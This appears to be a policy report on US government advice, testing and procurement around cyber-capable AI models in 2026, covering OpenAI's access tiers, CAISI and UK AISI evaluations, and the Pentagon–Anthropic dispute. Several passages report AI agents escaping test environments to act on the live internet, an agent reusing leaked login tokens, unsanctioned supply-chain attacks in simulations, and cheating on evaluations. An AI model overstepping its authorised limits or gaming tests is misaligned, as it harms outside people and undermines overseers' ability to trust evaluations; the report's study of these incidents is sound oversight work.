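In late April, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) met with about 30 industry representatives and sent companies written questions, with answers due that Friday. Politico's *White House presses tech companies for support on AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) gives the fullest account, based on four anonymous sources and a copy of one list of questions. OpenAI and Anthropic attended, and Gold reports that Google and major banks did too.

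The date of the meeting is uncertain. Politico dates it to a Tuesday, and Rambler's *Белый дом попросил IT-компании помочь в борьбе с кибератаками на базе ИИ*, a Russian retelling of Politico's story, gives the date as 28 April. Gold dates it to a Thursday. Either Politico or Gold may have the day wrong, or there may have been two meetings. Cybersecitalia's *AI cyber, la Casa Bianca coinvolge le big tech* also retells Politico's story, so it doesn't independently confirm Politico's account.

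ONCD asked which widely used coding projects should come first, how government and business could work together on efforts like Project Glasswing, and how to get fixes to infrastructure operators without alerting attackers. It also asked companies which systems they had already tested with AI and what they planned to scan and repair next. Another question was "What is the most effective role for the government?"

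The government made the clearest request for advice in the April record. The answers could still have affected access, since a list of the most important coding projects would also help identify which maintainers need a capable model first. But some representatives found the questions vague, and some didn't want to reveal internal security practices without a clear reason.

OpenAI hoped for advice in return. Baker told Gold that the company would "take some guidance from the White House" on where officials wanted to drive the work. OpenAI may not have received much guidance at first. In a profile of the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, Politico (2026) reported worries that the White House was falling behind while companies and agencies waited for clear federal guidance.

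By 19 May, ONCD was briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. In September, Cairncross was still describing the process only in general terms, speaking in MeriTalk's *Cairncross* of "an enormous amount of work" across agencies and with industry without saying which companies had advised on what.

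### Telling advice from a sales meeting

In a demonstration, the developer shows people what a product can do. In a sales meeting, it tries to get them to use the product, even if the first months are free. In a request for advice, it asks a question whose answer could change its decision. One event can include all three, so a company's own description of it is a poor guide. The table applies the four accountability questions to each event and gives the description the evidence best supports.

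| Event | Who took part | What the organiser asked | What changed | Who outside can check | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Washington event or events, April | About 50 federal practitioners; Pentagon, White House, DHS and DARPA at the workshop | Nothing known about tiers; feedback to come later | Access opened to all levels of government, with no proven link | Reporters, from attendees and OpenAI | Demonstration |
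| Five Eyes briefings, April | Five countries; agencies unnamed | Whether they would apply | Unknown | Nobody so far; Reuters could not verify it | Sales meeting |
| State contacts, April | Unnamed states | Whether they wanted access | States could apply, with no proven link | Nobody, without a named state | Sales meeting |
| Anthropic's briefings before 7 April | Unnamed senior officials | Unknown | Possibly the timing of the warning to banks | Nobody; Anthropic confirms only that it gave briefings | Briefing |
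| Amodei's White House visit, 17 April | Amodei, Wiles, Bessent; Politico adds Cairncross | How to work together, including on agencies' access | Nothing known | Readers of two short statements | Negotiation |
| House staff briefings, 23 April | Committee staff, OpenAI and Anthropic separately | Unknown | Unknown | Committee members, within classification rules | Briefing |
| ONCD meeting, late April | About 30 industry representatives | A written list of questions | Possibly the July coordination group | Politico, through a leaked list | Request for advice, by the government |

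On the public evidence, none of the OpenAI events was clearly a request for advice. OpenAI's sentence could still be true, because useful advice often comes in private calls. It is also a weak claim, since a plan can be "informed by" a conversation that only confirmed what the company already thought.

Defenders can't judge a tool without seeing it, and they may say something useful while deciding whether to apply, so the "sales meeting" label isn't an accusation either. But the developer hears mainly from people who want access. They have good reason to complain that vetting is slow, and less reason to argue that a tier admits too many people.

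NATO's communications agency is an OpenAI customer. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, says in Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026) that wider use of the models will help the agency control costs, compare competing products and make procurement decisions. Neither the agency nor OpenAI has said that the agency has also advised the company on who should get access.

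### What the action plan asks of government

Advice from officials would most likely appear in the plan's second pillar, on coordination between government and industry, but most of that pillar is about advice and help that OpenAI wanted to receive in the future.

OpenAI first asks governments to help "validate" two risks: that rivals in hostile countries will quickly copy these capabilities, and that attackers already spread their work across several models and accounts. It says a shared view of the threat would help align decisions about access, safeguards, monitoring and escalation. This is the plan's most direct link between government advice and the tiers.

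The word "validate" suggests that OpenAI had already made up its mind. Much of its case for broad access depends on the first risk, but the plan doesn't address whether OpenAI would slow down if an intelligence agency thought rivals were three years away.

The next proposal is to share intelligence faster about attackers, their tools and their methods of getting around safeguards. OpenAI would use it to detect misuse earlier and to adjust what its models refuse. Officials clearly know things about these threats that OpenAI doesn't, and good information could lead the company to loosen safeguards as well as tighten them. OpenAI also wants help choosing priority sectors, and asks other AI developers to share signs of abuse through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

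The most ambitious proposal is a government-led, real-time coordination hub where AI companies and cloud providers would share information about threats and deploy urgent fixes. In July, the administration announced a similar group, which the June order had called for. The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, a Reuters story, describes a group in which AI developers and operators of essential services share the flaws they find and avoid duplicating work.

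OpenAI may have helped put the idea on the agenda. But ONCD had asked around 30 industry representatives about similar problems in April, and officials may have thought of it themselves. Cairncross did not say which developers had joined.

The plan attributes none of its rules to advice that OpenAI received. For example, OpenAI says it started with the financial sector because banks are a prime target and global stability depends on them. Treasury pressure is also a plausible explanation, since Bessent and Powell had met the banks three weeks earlier, but OpenAI could have reached its reasons without the Treasury.

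The plan to reach small hospitals and water utilities partly through programmes supported by the cyber agency CISA has the same problem. OpenAI doesn't say whether CISA had told it that those programmes could reach them. In October, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project. That makes CISA's view in April worth knowing, though it doesn't prove the programmes had failed.

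### How far secrecy explains the missing names

There's a good case for holding these conversations in private. When Anthropic briefed officials, 99 per cent of the flaws its model had found still had no patch, according to Cyber Daily. A public session on the details would have helped attackers find them. Companies also speak less freely in public, and some at the ONCD meeting were reluctant to describe their security even to the government. The work was also urgent. The White House asked for written answers within days, while a public consultation can take months.

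These are mostly reasons to keep what people said confidential, and much weaker reasons to withhold the names of the organisations that took part. Baker named the Pentagon, the White House, DHS and DARPA to CNN at about the time OpenAI published a plan that named none of them, so OpenAI evidently didn't think their attendance had to stay secret. Either those four weren't the experts it had in mind, or it left them out of the plan when it could have named them.

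OpenAI has since published much more sensitive details about its government users. Help Net Security, covering OpenAI's November announcement, reports that Poland's cyber response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik's network equipment. MikroTik had already released fixes, which made the flaws much safer to discuss. Still, if a national security agency can disclose which company's software it examined, it can probably disclose that it advised OpenAI.

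The White House has shown that a meeting can be summarised publicly without disclosing everything. On 11 March, OMB hosted federal security leaders and technology companies to discuss how agencies could use AI in cyber defence. The *Readout of the White House Convening on Artificial Intelligence for Cyber Defense* (2026) names the agencies whose officials led the discussion, but not the companies that attended. It lists six takeaways, including that weak security basics limit what AI tools can do for an agency. The subject was less sensitive than access to Mythos Preview, but OpenAI could have published a similar page about its April conversations without revealing any vulnerabilities.

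Some reasons for anonymity are stronger. An intelligence agency's interest in a model may reveal something about the agency's work. An agency might also worry that people would read its name as an endorsement. An official who advised Anthropic in early April also faced a political risk, because the president had banned agencies from using the company. OpenAI had no such dispute and could have named the civilian agencies, saying only that intelligence officials had also contributed.

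Commercial advisers may have asked for confidentiality, and a bank might not want to publicise its worries. But OpenAI had already named 17 companies in its access programme, and in August it published *A call for collective action on cyber defense* with more than 100 named signatories, including Google, Microsoft and several banks. A company willing to sign a public position on cyber defence might still reasonably want to keep its advice about a competitor's access private. An excluded competitor would most want to know about that advice.

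Two of Politico's sources said officials had asked people at the ONCD meeting to sign non-disclosure agreements, so OpenAI, if it signed one, may be unable to reveal what it recommended there. But if the meeting took place on 28 April, it came only a day or two before OpenAI published the plan, so the agreements would do little to explain the company's silence about earlier conversations.

OpenAI can explain where its proposals come from when it chooses to. In October it published *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a successor to the April action plan. The paper cites OpenAI's investigation of how its own models broke out of a test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a reason for stronger security standards. Readers can judge whether that incident supports the proposed standards, but they can't assess the conversations behind the April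 plan in the same way.

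## Government testing before and after release

Government institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first two agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It announced three more on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

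The agreements let CAISI evaluate a model before and after its public release and do other research with the developer. CAISI said in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released, but it didn't list them. CAISI also didn't say in the announcement whether a developer must wait for the results before releasing a model. If developers don't have to wait, the results may come too late to affect the release.

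### From the agreement to the results

The developer gives government testers a copy of the model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Testing without safeguards shows roughly what an attacker could do after stealing the model or getting around its restrictions. Testers need the restricted version to test the safeguards, which they do by trying to trick the model into helping.

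On 16 April, two days after offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest tiers of TAC, OpenAI announced that CAISI and UK AISI also had access to the model "so that they can conduct evaluations". This wording suggests that much of the testing was still to come when OpenAI set the tiers, though the institutes may have started testing before the announcement.

The testers then choose tasks. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden "flag". A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many such steps into one attack. Testers repeat the tasks, since a model may succeed once and fail the next time. They also cap the number of tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). A higher cap lets the model work longer and usually raises its score.

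CAISI shares its work with the rest of government through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. Evaluators from these agencies can join the tests and give feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, though other agencies are responsible for the June order's classified tests.

Testing can cause harm. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* describes a challenge that UK AISI ran 122 times across several models in July. In ten of those runs, an AI agent left the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took some. Neither company sells its model in the configuration UK AISI tested. In October, UK AISI described changes to the security of its tests and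 said that work remained.

### What UK AISI has measured

Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos Preview. An outside measurement was useful because Anthropic had an interest in how people saw the model's abilities. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out in *That Mythos moment* that UK AISI had also been testing models' cyber skills since 2023 and could compare this model with earlier ones on the same tasks.

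According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

The harder test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first looking around to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model started with access to the network and instructions to attack it, and had up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts.

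In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported results for GPT-5.5 and a later version of Mythos Preview. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added figures for Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and the leading American models.

| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | Average steps completed, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
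| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | None | 16 |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | Shown only in a chart |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | Shown only in a chart |
| Leading closed models, unnamed in the text | July 2026 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best | 28.5 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI, China) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

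Ten attempts is a small sample. If the attempts are independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from about 26% to 88%, so the increase from three to six could be partly luck. But in three of ten attempts, the newer checkpoint also finished "Cooling Tower", a second range that the first version had failed. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Together, the two results make a real improvement much more likely.

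UK AISI also estimates how quickly these skills are growing, based on how long a human expert would need for the tasks a model completes 80% of the time when limited to 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes. In February, UK AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

It is hard to say how far they beat it. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the low cap. UK AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. In July it also reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some high scores may reflect shortcuts rather than the skill being tested.

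UK AISI's September evaluation of GPT-6 Astra tested whether the model would attack targets without permission. It found that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This matters for access because vetting only addresses bad users, and an honest defender with a verified identity could still set off an attack she never asked for.

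### Why a score doesn't settle who gets access

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each finished the test "The Last Ones" three times in ten. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to a small group, while OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. The same result on this test did not lead to the same decision about access, though the companies may have seen other differences between the models.

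UK AISI's cyber ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Many real networks are weakly defended, so this finding could support either restricting the model or giving it to the people who run those networks.

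The tests also leave out much of what a developer needs to know to set an access tier. They measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, but most customers use it with them on. They don't show whether Persona would catch an impostor, or whether a hospital with access has the staff to install the patches.

Tests are more directly useful for deciding how long to restrict a model, because they can show how far freely downloadable ("open-weight") models lag behind. In its first public analysis of this gap, UK AISI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the leading closed models. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

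Kimi K3 roughly fits this estimate. Moonshot released it in July, and it averaged 17 steps on the range, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February. But it finished the whole attack once, only a little over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines can get around its safeguards anyway.

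Anthropic waited six months, from April to October, before opening its Mythos models to more defenders. That wait is within UK AISI's range for the gap, but UK AISI measured the gap using earlier Anthropic models, and the match could be a coincidence.

### Has a test result changed access?

There doesn't appear to be a documented case from 2026 in which a CAISI or UK AISI result moved a cyber-capable model to another tier or changed its release date.

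GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a test changing access, and OpenAI relied mainly on its own tests. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company concluded from expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations that it couldn't rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that asks a model to turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI worried that material from the benchmark had contaminated the result, so it built an internal version covering June to August 2026.

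According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company responded by encrypting its copies of Astra, monitoring the model's use of tools and pausing any internal work that didn't meet the new rules. It later restricted customers' access. Government testers may have been among the experts OpenAI consulted, but the company based its decision largely on its own measurements.

In June, the Commerce Department blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI, which is part of the department, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the tests seem to have had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle between people close to the president.

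Government tests are most likely to have made a difference to safeguards. A tester who gets round a safeguard can show the developer how, and the developer can fix the problem without reconsidering who should have the model. CAISI says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no examples. UK AISI wrote in September 2025 about working with Anthropic and OpenAI to improve the security of their models. An outsider cannot tell from either statement whether a particular 2026 model reached its users with a safeguard that government testers had asked for.

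The July incident led OpenAI to reconsider testers' access. CyberScoop reports that UK AISI and Irregular, a private testing firm, had both told OpenAI about models going beyond the intended limits of a test. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to recover accounts by reusing login tokens that another agent had left on GitHub. OpenAI said it would review its procedures for outside testing, focusing on the riskier evaluations. Tighter procedures could prevent another incident, but they could also make it harder for an institute to run the most informative tests.

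### What CAISI and UK AISI publish

UK AISI names the American models it tests and publishes their scores. CAISI's recent detailed reports are mostly about Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison.

| | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| American models | A total of over 40 evaluations; scores for some models as a comparison in reports on Chinese ones | Separate posts on Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra |
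| Chinese models | Reports on several DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models | An analysis of the open-weight gap; Kimi K3, jointly with CAISI |
| Method | Benchmarks, token budgets and statistical model | Design of the ranges, number of attempts, token budgets and limits |
| Advice on a particular model's tiers | None known | None known |

In April, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, including 285 difficult capture-the-flag cybersecurity challenges. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of these challenges and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 46%. CAISI estimated from a sample that DeepSeek would solve 32%.

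To compare models across subjects, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. The method gives each model a capability score and each task a difficulty score, and the model's chance of success depends on the gap between them. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek's. CAISI published similar work on Kimi K2 Thinking and earlier DeepSeek models.

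CAISI can publish an American model's cyber score when it wants to. Its focus on China follows partly from its instructions. The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models "as appropriate." Democratic Representative Ro Khanna quotes this directive in a letter to the Commerce Department that also complains about instability at the agency (Khanna 2026).

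CAISI's predecessor was more open about American models. In late 2024, it and UK AISI jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published reports on both. Republican Senator Ted Budd wants CAISI to publish more again. On 30 June, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) announced his letter to the national cyber director and the head of OSTP. In it, Budd argued that more research from CAISI would help the companies that build models and benchmarks, and that understanding frontier AI would matter more as other industries adopted it. The Kimi K3 report came out about three weeks later, but nothing public connects it to the letter.

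CAISI has some reason to be cautious about publishing results. Some of its testing is classified, and a developer that expects every bad result to be published may share less information. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that voluntary information-sharing would probably be insufficient as companies had more to lose from transparency.

But UK AISI tests models from the same companies and publishes success rates without publishing exploits. It has continued to get access to new models after publishing these rates. It doesn't publish everything either. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers research on more than 30 systems over two years, far more than have their own post.

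### The dispute over CAISI's capacity

Critics say CAISI has too few people and too little computing power for the work the government gives it. The think tank IFP wrote that the US government was largely unprepared for Mythos and GPT-5.5, despite more than a year of warnings. It estimated that CAISI's tasks would cost $52 million: $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running evaluations, $10.2 million for sharing findings and working with industry, and $3.5 million for bringing in experts. Computing power, contractors and other staff could raise the total to $84 million.

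The amount of computing power used in a test affects the results. Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" can use a billion tokens for one model, and UK AISI thinks scores would keep rising if it raised its limit. An institute that can't afford long runs will tend to underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

CAISI allowed one million weighted tokens for each capture-the-flag task in the DeepSeek evaluation, while UK AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens on its harder tasks. The two institutes count tokens differently, and UK AISI uses a low cap itself to compare models over time, so CAISI's lower limit doesn't prove that it was short of money. CAISI also took part in the Kimi K3 evaluation, which used UK AISI's full limit of 100 million tokens.

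CAISI doesn't seem to have answered the criticism directly. The closest thing to a reply is its May announcement, in which its director, Chris Fall, said the new agreements would "help us scale our work in the public interest". CAISI has done 40 evaluations in total and uses experts from other agencies, which suggests that it can do more than its own budget implies. Two sources told Transformer that CAISI was continuing its frontier testing as before.

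Those points show that CAISI is active, but a total number of evaluations doesn't distinguish a few days with one benchmark from months of work. The agency has also had trouble keeping a leader. Axios reported that Fall resigned in July after three months, and Khanna's August letter said the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, was filling in until the administration chose a successor.

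## Federal, state and local agencies as both advisers and users

CAISI's job is to measure models. Most of the other agencies that advise on access also want to use the models, and an agency's role can change quickly, as the Treasury's did. On 2 March 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products. By mid-April, the Treasury wanted to use Mythos Preview to find flaws in its own software, and Bessent had urged Wall Street's leaders to use the model on theirs, according to The Straits Times. In June, the president's order gave the Treasury a part in developing the government's classified tests of such models.

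### Federal agencies wait for Mythos Preview

At least two federal bodies were among the first 40 or so organisations with access to the model, according to Axios, which also reported that the NSA was testing it. The Energy Department wanted access too, to look for weaknesses in the electric grid, according to another Axios report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk and banned it*. One administration official accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to get agencies to listen.

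Most agencies had to wait for the White House. In a 14 April email about safeguards, headed "Mythos Model Access", OMB's Gregory Barbaccia thanked people who had offered to help and told them to expect more information "in the coming weeks". He didn't promise agencies access or give a date for it. OMB then played down the email. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was "no OMB policy process happening on this issue".

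On 28 April, Barbaccia said that no federal agency had deployed Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *Federal CIO cautious on Anthropic’s Mythos despite planned rollout* (2026). That seems to conflict with news reports, later cited by a federal court, that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy it. He may have meant that agencies were only testing the model, or he may not have known about every agency's arrangement with Anthropic.

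Barbaccia's knowledge of Mythos came from evaluations and benchmarks, which he called "laboratory learnings". He said it was still unclear how well the model would do against a network with human defenders and alarms. UK AISI's tests hadn't answered that question either. Agencies could have helped answer it by trying the model on their own networks, but most didn't have it.

Around the same time, the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies work with Anthropic again, according to The Decoder's *White House moves to restore Anthropic access after Pentagon standoff*. If officials finished it, the people who needed it don't seem to have received it. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) cites five anonymous sources who described federal technology chiefs in June as frustrated with ONCD. One source said many agencies were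 "arbitrarily blocked" while private companies used the model, and that officials faced a "general prohibition" on further contact with Anthropic. Another said nobody had briefed them.

Anthropic itself briefed the technology chiefs on its model in early May, before they had clear advice from their own government.

ONCD didn't comment, and the sources didn't all agree. One said the office had lobbied for broader access in some cases, but warned that access alone would achieve little because an agency still has to check the flaws a model finds and decide what to do about them.

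CISA had no access to Mythos Preview in late April. On 11 June, Kelley reported that officials had considered having CISA scan other agencies' networks with the model (*White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). By 17 June, CISA had had full access for about a week but no clear guidance from the White House (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). The June order had made CISA an adviser on which models the government should review. The agency got full use of Mythos Preview, the best-known of these models, about a week later.

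### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, began over restrictions on how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over cyber defence. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

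On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he threatened that he would designate the company a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. The court pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

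Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Within days the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA began cutting off at least some access. Offices in the Commerce Department also removed Anthropic's products, although the department's CAISI tests Anthropic's models.

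Hegseth's formal designation on 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". This difference in wording helps explain why the courts reached opposite results.

The California court suspended the ban on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for public criticism, and that Anthropic had no way to alter or shut down a model after the Pentagon deployed it.

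The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under the second law, and on 25 September upheld the designation two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant and required only a reasonable concern about national security, such as the risk that Claude would refuse to cooperate during an operation. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

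The California injunction still blocks the first designation, while the D.C. ruling lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its contracts, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Under Secretary Emil Michael could therefore insist after the August ruling that Anthropic was still a designated risk, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

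The case isn't over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse argued that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

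MeriTalk reported that, after the D.C. Circuit's April decision, Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could continue working with other agencies. The court rulings therefore don't explain why civilian agencies were still waiting in June. If officials faced a general prohibition on dealing with Anthropic, it outlasted the injunction and probably came from the White House.

The Pentagon's position is harder to explain, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was testing Mythos while the department's lawyers argued that Anthropic couldn't be trusted. The NSA could reasonably study a model to learn what attackers might do with it without trusting its maker. But the government was also discussing wider collaboration on Mythos, and the California court took this as evidence that officials didn't really fear sabotage.

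### OpenAI's easier route

OpenAI had no such dispute and gained at least one customer because of Anthropic's. The State Department moved its internal AI system from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's older GPT-4.1, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI makes frontier model available to critical cyber defenders*.

In late April OpenAI opened TAC to all levels of government and began offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to federal defenders. Agencies go through the same vetting as companies, which guards against favouritism but also means that an agency could be advising OpenAI on its access tiers while its own application is pending.

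A federal agency also needs to know that a cloud service will protect its data, and the government uses the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) to check this. An assessor tests the service against a standard set of security controls, which are stricter for more sensitive data. Other agencies can then rely on the result without repeating the whole review. On 4 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the GPT-5.6 models had become available through a FedRAMP-authorised version of ChatGPT Enterprise.

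FedRAMP assesses the security of the service that runs a model. It doesn't assess how well the model can hack or who should get a version that refuses less, so an agency that wanted fewer refusals still needed OpenAI's approval. GPT-5.6 reached the government weeks after one of the models had taken part in an autonomous attack, and FedRAMP wasn't designed to assess that either.

Authorisation doesn't guarantee that a supplier will keep its government customers. Claude received FedRAMP High authorisation in June 2025. Eight months later, on the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for other agencies, suspended every Anthropic model on its shared AI platform.

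OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement that GSA and OpenAI announced on 10 September 2026. From 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028, federal agencies pay nothing for licences that normally cost $15 per user per month, and they pay half price for usage. OpenAI extended the same offer to state, local and tribal governments. The governments now eligible employ about 23 million people.

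OpenAI also changed who gets into its tiers, saying it would approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, the lower restricted tier, at half price. A local government therefore seems to need only verification, while a company must also pass OpenAI's unpublished suitability check.

Local governments may not gain much from Daybreak Blue, because it unlocks little advanced offensive work. A government team that needs to prove that a difficult exploit works must request Daybreak Red and pay the standard commercial price.

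OpenAI doesn't say whether any government asked for the new rule. The company had a good commercial reason to introduce it anyway, because the rule makes it easier to sign up millions of public employees.

### What state and local governments contributed

OpenAI gives examples from two states in its September announcement. Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time it takes to digitise a tax form from as much as two weeks to 15 minutes. North Carolina's treasurer used ChatGPT to identify millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property that could go back to residents. Neither example involves cyber defence or advice on who should get a cyber-capable model.

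The April accounts are no more specific. OpenAI and Axios named no states, and cited no comments on the tier rules from a state security chief or an association such as NASCIO, which represents state chief information officers. State officials may have given advice in private, or published comments that OpenAI hasn't cited. OpenAI and Axios describe states only as customers or possible customers.

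The September agreement fits this pattern. OpenAI announced it with a federal agency and extended the terms to everyone else. States could accept or decline the offer, but OpenAI doesn't describe asking any of them who belongs in Blue or Red.

OpenAI wrote that "Public servants should help shape how AI is used in government" and that this starts with giving them access. This is partly right, because a county can't say much about a tool it has never tried. But a county that adopts ChatGPT only decides how its own staff use it. To influence the tiers of access to cyber-capable models, it would have to comment on a rule that also applies to other organisations.

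States could probably give OpenAI useful advice on such rules, because some provide security services to counties and school districts. OpenAI limits ordinary Daybreak access to an organisation's internal work, so a state might ask whether a county's network counts as internal. It might also ask who should sign the application for a town with no IT staff. The answers could determine how many small governments can use the access OpenAI has offered them.

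### When the adviser is also a customer

| Agency | Advice and testing | Use | Power over models or purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Tests models | Was testing Mythos Preview in April | Determines which models the June order covers |
| CISA | Helps develop classified tests; advises the NSA's director | Has had full Mythos Preview access since about 10 June | Can issue binding security directives to civilian agencies |
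| Treasury | Helps develop classified tests; urged banks to use Mythos | Sought Mythos in April | Ended its own use of Anthropic's products in March |
| Commerce | CAISI tests models | Some offices removed Anthropic's products in March | Effectively banned an Anthropic model for two weeks in June |
| Pentagon | Tests models before deploying them | Began using Claude before the dispute | Designated Anthropic a supply chain risk |
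| GSA | None known | Buys for other agencies | Suspended Anthropic's models; made the discount agreement with OpenAI |

An agency that wants to use a model has a reason to recommend access tiers that favour agencies like itself. Government defenders may deserve priority anyway, but a small hospital that disagrees probably isn't consulted.

The NSA also gathers foreign intelligence, which can involve exploiting flaws in software. When a vendor patches a flaw, the agency may lose a way into a target. If the NSA advised a developer to keep access narrow, it might be worried about criminals, but the advice would also help preserve flaws the agency could use. Nothing public suggests that the NSA has given such advice. Outsiders couldn't judge whether this conflict mattered without knowing what the agency recommended and why.

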